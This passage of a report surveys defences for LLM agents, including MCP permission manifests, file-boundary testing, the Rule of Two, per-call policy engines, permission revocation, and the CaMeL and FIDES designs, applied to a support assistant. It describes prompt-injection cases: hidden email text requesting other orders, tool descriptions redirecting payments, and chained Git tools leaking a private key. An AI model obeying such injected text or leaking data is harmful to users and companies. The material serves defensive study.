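To check the results, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. Each manifest covered 17 possible permissions, for a total of 816 entries, and the generated manifests matched the handwritten ones on 787 of them (96.4%). The two manifests were identical for 28 servers.

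The 96.4% is less impressive than it looks because it includes permissions that both manifests correctly left out. It is easy to agree, for example, that a weather service doesn't need a microphone. Of the 29 mismatches, 23 were permissions that the generated manifest had missed. In a larger set of 296 servers, only four permissions appeared in about half the manifests or more. If the 48 servers needed about four permissions each, the generator missed roughly one in eight. Bühler and colleagues report that it found 96% of the needed permissions, but with 23 missed, the servers would have to need more than 11 permissions each on average.

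They also sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and about three-quarters didn't reply. Of the 21 who gave a verdict, 17 accepted the manifest as correct. One developer objected that a server needed only certain environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to a program), not all of them.

A manifest can show the company that a supposedly local tool contacts outside computers, which would add a crossing to the map. But it doesn't show what data the tool sends or whose permissions it uses. The company also couldn't generate a manifest for the courier's parcel-tracking server, because the server's code is on the courier's computers.

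### Access beyond a tool's stated job

A tool may legitimately need to read files and still read the wrong ones. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, looked for this problem in MCP servers that run on a user's own computer. For a tool t in a particular installation d, they define a violation as:

```
Reach(t) ⊄ B(t; d)
```

For a tool t, Reach(t) is the set of file accesses an attacker could cause by influencing the tool's arguments. B(t; d) is the set of accesses justified by the tool's description and how the user installed it. The tool violates its boundary if an attacker can cause any access outside B(t; d).

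Their program, MCP-FSD, first uses a language model to find code where an argument might lead to an unsafe file access. It then infers the tool's proper boundary from its description, settings and code, places fake credentials outside that boundary, and runs three tests:

| Sandbox | File requested | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Fake credentials | The tool returns the contents |
| On | An ordinary file within the boundary | The tool works normally |
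| On | Fake credentials | The tool doesn't return the contents |

The first test shows that the leak is real. The others show that a sandbox with the inferred boundary can stop it without breaking the tool's normal function.

The study catalogued 21,097 servers. The initial code check produced results for 4,292 and flagged 2,818 of these, while the full tests confirmed 150 cases. The full tests covered only selected candidates that could be run, and one server could have several flaws, so the difference between 2,818 and 150 doesn't mean that the other warnings were false.

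One confirmed case, CVE-2026-27735, involved Anthropic's server for Git, a program that tracks changes to files. The server's tool for adding files to the next saved version didn't check that they were inside the project folder. An attacker who influenced the tool's arguments could make it add a private key from elsewhere on the computer. Adding the key didn't reveal it, but a second tool, which displays pending changes, then returned its contents. Each call looked like routine Git work. Anthropic fixed the flaw by passing the request to Git's own command-line program, which rejects files outside the project.

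MCP-FSD tests only the sequences of calls it is given, so it doesn't systematically search for combinations of tools that together leak data. The company's map can help find these combinations because it shows which tools write data that others later read.

### What recorded runs add

Traces of the support assistant's activity reveal crossings that are missing from the map. They also contain evidence that code analysis can't provide, including results from servers whose code the company can't read. PRISM and Sightline can use the real prompts and answers in these traces, whereas both research teams had to invent plausible values because they couldn't collect real ones at scale.

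But a trace doesn't directly show what influenced the model. If an email enters the context and a database query follows, the model may have based the query on the email, the employee's question or both. Putting a marked phrase in a document, as the boundary register's tests do, can settle some cases. If the phrase appears in a reply, note or log, the document's text reached that place. If it doesn't, the model may still have paraphrased the text or used it to choose between "yes" and "no".

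Another approach is to remove an input and check whether the output becomes less likely. This can fail if the same information appears twice. If order number 4417 is in both the email and the order record, the model can still produce it after the company removes either one. When Xu and colleagues added two extra copies of an input, the method's score for distinguishing a used input from an unrelated one fell from 92.9–96.6% to 54.0–68.8%, where 50% is chance. A company using this method therefore has to remove every copy at once.

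NeuroTaint, a tool that Xu and colleagues mention, traces semantic influence through recorded agent runs, but it too covers only inputs the agent has already received.

### Which flows ought to be allowed

These tools show what can happen or did happen, but someone still has to decide what should be allowed. The refund policy and the recall memo might both be internal documents that reach the support assistant through the same search code. Taint analysis would find the same route for both, even though the company wants the assistant to use the policy in replies to customers and keep the memo secret.

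MCP-FSD infers the boundary a developer intended, but Huang and colleagues didn't measure how accurately it does so. It would report legitimate access as a flaw if it inferred too narrow a boundary, and miss real flaws if the boundary was too broad. Huang and colleagues consider documented folders, explicit settings and existing checks strong evidence of a developer's intentions, and tool names weak evidence. For example, a tool called `read_build_log` might be meant to read one log or any log on the computer.

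AgentBound has a similar limit. In one of its tests, a malicious tool description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to another account. The sandbox didn't stop this because the transfer tool was still contacting a service it was allowed to use, and a list of permissions can't show which account the user meant to pay.

The boundary register can supply the missing rule. If the rule is that a lookup may return only the identified customer's orders, an analyser can search for code that queries the table without that restriction.

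## Enforcing the boundaries on the map

The support assistant's register lists three unenforced rules. Replies must not contain anything from staff-only documents, notes must not contain free text derived from emails, and the provider's log must not contain restricted documents. The simplest way to enforce such rules is to limit which abilities an agent may combine in one session. More precise controls check each tool call or track each piece of data. They let the agent do more useful work with the same protection, but they depend on correctly written rules and labels.

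### Limits on combining capabilities

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three abilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. Meta says an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session, its actions need human approval or another reliable form of validation.

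| Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | In the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| "Exposure to untrusted content" | [A] "process untrustworthy inputs" | Customer emails, delivery instructions in order records |
| "Access to your private data" | [B] "access to sensitive systems or private data" | Orders, internal documents, saved notes |
| Ability to "externally communicate in a way that could be used to steal your data" | [C] "change state or communicate externally" | Replies and, under the Rule of Two only, new notes |

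The trifecta covers only data theft. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomes Meta's version because it also covers attacks that change something, such as one that writes a false note.

The support assistant has all three properties under either rule. A single tool can also have all three. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues written by an attacker, access private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed the private data.

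To follow the Rule of Two, the company would have to give up one property:

| Property removed | Change to the assistant | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads only text from trusted senders | Help with most customer emails |
| B | It can't access orders, internal documents or notes | Answers about a particular order |
| C | Staff approve each reply, and the assistant saves no notes | Automatic replies and shared notes |

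Only the last option keeps the support tool useful, but it depends on staff reading the drafts carefully. Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning.

Meta also allows an agent's configuration to change during a session. For example, an agent could browse the internet without access to private data, then gain that access after the application permanently turns off its outside communication. The support assistant could read a courier's website, lose the ability to send replies or save notes, and then search internal documents to answer an employee. Starting a new session also works, provided the new session doesn't load notes derived from a customer's email.

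### Attacks that need only two properties

An agent without private data can still do harm if it reads untrusted text and can change something. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) recorded four successful attacks on a DeepSeek model running without access controls. Only one stole private data, by getting the model to post a secret on a web page. In the others, the model made a transfer to the attacker, removed a user from a workspace and sent a colleague a phishing link.

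Meta's wording largely answers this objection, because property B includes sensitive systems as well as private data. A bank account is a sensitive system even if the attacker learns nothing from it. An agent without property B can change only things of little importance, such as files in an isolated test environment. But the developer has to decide which systems are sensitive, and the rule gives little guidance on that.

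Harm can also occur without untrusted text. No attacker was involved when the coding assistant sent production passwords to an outside AI service. It only needed access to the passwords and a connection to the service. Meta says the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and describes it as a supplement to least privilege.

Both rules are therefore better at identifying a dangerous design than at showing that a design is safe. They are also too coarse to reflect some real improvements. Limiting order lookups to the customer who wrote the email removes most of the danger, but the assistant still has access to private data, so it still counts as having property B.

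### Checks on each tool call

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there. A policy engine can decide this for each call. It is an ordinary program between the model and the tools, and under *default denial* it refuses every call that no rule allows. The support assistant's policy might be:

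```
get_order     allow if the order belongs to the identified customer
save_note     allow if the note contains only approved fixed fields
send_reply    allow if the recipient is the address on the account
              and an employee has approved this exact text
other calls   deny
```

The second rule fills one of the register's gaps, because a fixed field can't hold an instruction for later sessions. The third rule doesn't keep staff-only information out of replies, because the engine checks the recipient and the approval but not where the text came from.

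In Liu's design, a call needs an active grant that matches the caller, the tool, the permitted scope and the resource. Some calls also need approval, but approval can't replace a missing grant. Ordinary code must identify the resource the call would affect, whatever name the model gives it. The grant must also allow for legitimate sharing. A simpler system in Liu's tests checked only who owned a note, so it refused a reader the owner had given access to.

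### A benchmark of runtime checks

Liu expresses these requirements as eight *invariants*, conditions that should hold even when the model follows an attacker's instruction. For example, a tool's description can't grant authority, an approval can be used only once, and each refusal leaves a record that identifies the request. Liu built two controllers that enforce all eight and compared them with weaker setups on 18 scripted violations and 25 legitimate workflows.

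| Setup | Violations that succeeded | Legitimate workflows completed |
|---|---|---|
| No checks on execution | 18 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
| Ownership checks, scanners and prompts, with every prompt approved | 11 of 18 | 24 of 25 |
| The same, with high-risk prompts declined | 3 of 18 | 14 of 25 |
| Either controller with all eight invariants | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |

The perfect scores show that both controllers meet their specification. They are weak evidence of how the controllers would handle unfamiliar attacks, because Liu wrote the invariants, the violations and both controllers. The more informative middle rows show that an operator who declined risky requests stopped most violations but also prevented 11 legitimate workflows from finishing.

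Liu also removed 16 checks from one controller, one at a time. Removing the grant check let six more violations succeed. Removing seven of the other checks let none succeed, but narrower tests exposed a flaw in six of those seven cases. A company can therefore pass a broad test while an important check is missing, which is a reason to give each row of the register its own test.

Liu then ran live models on 24 tasks from AgentDojo, which simulates email, travel, banking and messaging. The attacker's text reached a recent GPT model in 141 of 144 sessions, but the model never attempted the attacker's goal. The DeepSeek model made ten calls towards such goals, and the controllers blocked all of them. In a follow-up with three more models, Liu rewrote failed attacks and tried again, but no model attempted the attacker's goal in any of the 209 conclusive trials. The evidence that the controllers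 stop a live model from carrying out an attack therefore rests on ten calls by one model.

The drawback is easier to see, because models completed fewer ordinary tasks with a controller. With no attack present, the GPT model completed 19 of the 24 tasks without a controller and 16 or 17 with one. In the follow-up, models completed 68 of 69 ordinary tasks without a controller, compared with 60 of 68 and 59 of 67 with the two controllers. Speed wasn't a problem, since a call through either controller took less than a millisecond, while the GPT model typically took 4.6 seconds to respond.

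Liu argues that the refusals were mostly sound, because about 97% of the 241 refused writes differed in substance from the benchmark's reference solution or used a tool that the solution didn't. But in the first set of tasks, 23 of the 40 refused calls unrelated to an attack differed from the solution only in a date, a time or a title, and a user might have accepted some of them. Liu also derived the grants from the reference solutions. A company has no reference solutions for future emails, so its rules will probably be either looser or more obstructive than Liu's.

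### Authority that expires with the task

A permission can be appropriate when the application grants it but become dangerous later. Chen and colleagues found that research on agent security was weak on revoking permissions. In *Lingering Authority* (2026), Santos-Grueiro studies this problem in coding agents and proposes PORTICO, a program that withdraws a permission when the part of the task that justified it ends.

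In one example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to a program:

1. The agent starts with access to one source file and its test.
2. It asks to edit a second file. The *task contract*, a list of permissions written in advance, allows this on request, so PORTICO issues a temporary reference to the file.
3. The agent edits the file through that reference.
4. The tests pass, and PORTICO cancels the reference.
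5. If the agent tries to use the reference again, PORTICO refuses before anything happens.

Only a trusted event, such as a test result from a process that PORTICO started, can end or renew a grant. The model's claim to have finished doesn't count. For the support assistant, the event could be an employee closing the customer's case. That is more precise than letting a credential expire after ten minutes, which may end access during a difficult case or leave it open after an easy one is finished.

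Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten tasks in the main comparison. PORTICO then refused all ten attempts to reuse a permission after its purpose had ended, while the other version allowed all ten. In six further cases, a live model was told to reuse an old permission to write files, alter the version-control system or contact an outside server. All six attempts succeeded when permissions were never withdrawn, and none succeeded when they were.

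These results confirm that revocation works as designed, but they don't show how often attackers exploit old permissions. The cost in unfinished work varied:

| Test | PORTICO | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 185 runs of bounded coding tasks | 161 completed | 180 completed with a fixed list of allowed tools |
| 14 tasks on real software projects | 14 completed | 14 completed without revocation |
| 42 further combinations of project task and model | 31 completed | 42 completed without revocation |

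PORTICO failed some tasks because a grant was too narrow or ended too early, or because the model didn't ask for a new one. On the bounded tasks, a version that allowed no temporary grants completed only 21% of the runs, so letting the model request more access recovered most of the lost work.

PORTICO also enforces any mistakes in the task contract, and it controls only the tools that go through it. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long contracts take to write. Withdrawing a permission doesn't remove text from the context, so the support assistant could still repeat an order record after losing access to the database. The application should therefore start a new context when it moves to another customer.

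### Secrets in permitted calls

Neither study's per-call checks can stop a permitted message from quoting a confidential document, such as the recall memo.

Liu tested this with real MCP servers and three kinds of control. *Per-call grants* check each call on its own. A *session budget* restricts what the agent may send after it has read something sensitive. A *handle* is a reference that lets the agent pass data to another tool without reading it.

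| Workflow | Per-call grants | Session budget | Handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to a file without a grant | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Read a secret, then send it to a permitted outside address | Leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Read a secret, then send an unrelated note | Completed | Refused | Completed |
| Send a secret that the agent already knows | Leaked | Blocked | Leaked |
| Copy a secret with a missing or wrong label | Leaked | Leaked | Leaked |

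Handles gave the best combination of security and usefulness, but they work only if the secret never enters the agent's context some other way. They also prevent some legitimate uses. In a separate test, the handle system would not display confidential text even when the task properly required it.

### Separating the planner from the text

The *two-model design*, also called the Dual LLM pattern, applies the same idea to untrusted text. Costa and colleagues credit it to Willison. One model, the planner, can request tools but doesn't read untrusted content. A second, *quarantined* model reads the content but has no tools. Ordinary code stores each of the second model's results in a named variable, which the planner can pass to a tool without seeing what it contains.

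Costa and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a request to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. Under their rule, only trusted text may influence the decision to send it.

| Design | What happens | Does it satisfy the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| One model | The planner reads the emails and writes the summary | No |
| One model with variables | The planner has to open the variable to summarise the emails | No |
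| Two models | The quarantined model puts a summary in a new variable, and the planner passes it on | Yes |

In the last design, a hostile email can still distort the summary, but it can't make the planner send it to somebody else.

Willison also wrote about a 2025 paper on such methods, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. He thinks published designs of this kind can help developers of whole applications but not people who combine tools from different sources themselves. Such users can't control how text moves between the tools, so he advises them to avoid the trifecta entirely.

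### One email through CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. According to Liu's summary, it derives the steps of the task and how data moves between them from the user's trusted request. It also attaches to each value permissions that restrict where it can go.

Suppose an employee asks the support assistant to answer a customer's email about the status of an order. The email concerns order 4417, but hidden text asks for order 5820 and the recall memo. A system built like CaMeL could turn the employee's request into a program:

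```
email  = read_current_email()
number = find_order_number(email)
order  = get_order(number)
reply  = draft_reply(email, order)
send_reply(reply)
```

The email would then go through these steps:

1. *Planning.* The planner writes the program from the employee's request alone. The email can't influence it, because nothing has loaded the email yet.
2. *Reading.* Ordinary code runs the first line and stores the email with a label showing that it came from a customer.
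3. *Extraction.* A quarantined model looks for the order number. The hidden text may cause it to return 5820 instead of 4417.
4. *Lookup.* The number carries the email's label. A policy checks that the order belongs to the identified customer, so it refuses 5820 and allows 4417.
5. *Drafting.* The quarantined model writes a reply from the email and the order record. It can't include the recall memo, because no line of the program searches internal documents.
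6. *Sending.* The reply carries the labels of both inputs. Code checks that the recipient may read both before it sends anything.

The hidden text could still make the reply rude or wrong. It couldn't add a search, choose another recipient or retrieve another customer's order.

The plan also has to suit an email that the planner hasn't read. Costa and colleagues call a task *data-independent* if the same sequence of actions works whatever the data contains. Forwarding an email is data-independent, but doing whatever the email reasonably requires is *data-dependent*, because a complaint and an address change need different tools. A program can have branches for expected cases, but an unexpected request needs a new plan or an employee's help.

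### How FIDES handles choices

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, lets the planner decide as it goes. FIDES hides a tool result only if adding it to the context would make the context's label stricter. The planner can therefore read the company's refund policy directly, while a customer's email goes into a variable.

When the next step depends on the email, the planner can query a quarantined model and restrict the form of its answer. For example, the model might classify the customer's request as a refund, a replacement, a delivery date or something else. The software that generates the answer allows only those four choices, so the email can't pass an instruction to the planner. The label records the answer's type as well as its source, so a policy can let a four-way choice influence the next step but block free text.

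A choice among four options carries at most two bits of information, but this limits only a single answer, not a whole session. Seven such answers can carry 14 bits, enough to identify any four-digit order number. Under Costa and colleagues' definition, combining two yes-or-no answers produces another yes-or-no label, so the label doesn't record how many answers the planner has used. A developer who wanted to limit the total would have to add a counter.

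With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo. Without policy checks, practical attacks succeeded against all the planners tested, including FIDES, so hiding text in variables isn't enough by itself. With the checks on, FIDES completed on average 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, an early reasoning model. Its extra mechanisms reduced task completion by 6.3% compared with the basic planner when the checks were off.

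These gains are relative to a planner under the same strict rules, not an unrestricted agent. Both models are also old. The improvement from GPT-4o to o1 suggests that newer models might use variables and restricted questions even better, but Liu's 2026 experiments didn't include FIDES or CaMeL.

### Why labels spread

Under the map's rules, combining data can make a label stricter but never more permissive, and saved data keeps its label in later sessions. FIDES applies the combined label to everything the model writes from a context. In a busy application, most data may eventually have a label that rules out most actions.

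Liu's session budget shows the effect on a small scale. It blocked the unrelated note because it couldn't detect whether the note contained any of the secret. In another test, after the agent read a calendar entry, it couldn't send a partner an unrelated meeting summary.

Developers can slow the spread by keeping data in variables, restricting the form of answers and starting new contexts. Costa and colleagues also describe a method that finds which messages influenced a response and regenerates it from those alone, which may justify a less strict label. In other cases, a person or a trusted program has to decide that a value is safe to release. That decision is an exception to the rule, so it needs its own row in the register.

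Label checks can fill the two gaps that the per-call policy left. To keep staff-only documents out of replies, code can block any draft whose label excludes the customer. The support assistant's provider logs every prompt, so the application also has to check the label before each model call. By default, FIDES treats model calls as harmless and checks only tool calls, but Costa and colleagues' framework allows this earlier check too. The check must cover the quarantined model as well, because a document hidden from the planner still reaches the provider if the provider runs both models.

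### Use in real products

It is unclear whether mainstream products use such designs. Microsoft researchers developed FIDES and published code and a tutorial, but neither shows that a Microsoft product uses it. PORTICO and Liu's controllers are also research software. Chen and colleagues reviewed work up to March 2026 and found 12 papers that proposed defences and only two about operating agents in practice.

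OpenAI's guide tells security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds. This suggests that vendors accept the case for checks outside the model, but it isn't evidence that their products track labels through a task. The claim that no mainstream product does so is plausible but unproven, since a vendor could track labels without publishing how.

Adoption has been slow for good reasons. A label system needs a label for every source and a policy for every tool, and users notice a refused task more readily than a prevented leak. The system is also easier to build for a fixed set of tools, as in the support assistant, than for a general agent whose users can connect new tools at any time.

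### Failures that correct enforcement allows

Suppose the company enforces every rule in the register. A customer sends a message about a kettle that arrived broken, and the message contains hidden instructions for the model to give the refund period as 90 days instead of 30. The model's reply goes to the right customer and contains only data that the customer may read. An employee approves the reply, as the integrity rule requires, but is busy and misses the error, so the company makes a promise it didn't intend.

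This kind of failure can happen without an attacker, because a model can make mistakes even with trustworthy data. Code can insert some facts, such as the refund period, directly from the policy instead of letting the model write them, but it can't check every sentence in a free-form reply.

An attacker can also waste resources through actions the policy permits. A long or confusing email may lead the agent to take extra steps or call expensive tools. Capping calls and spending would limit the cost, but the customer might then get no answer.

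Finally, the rule may be wrong. Every control in Liu's tests released a secret whose label was missing or incorrect, and PORTICO allows anything its task contract permits by mistake. If someone marks the recall memo as suitable for customers, the label check will approve a reply that quotes it. The register's test with a marked document wouldn't reveal the mistake unless that document got its label through the same process as the memo.
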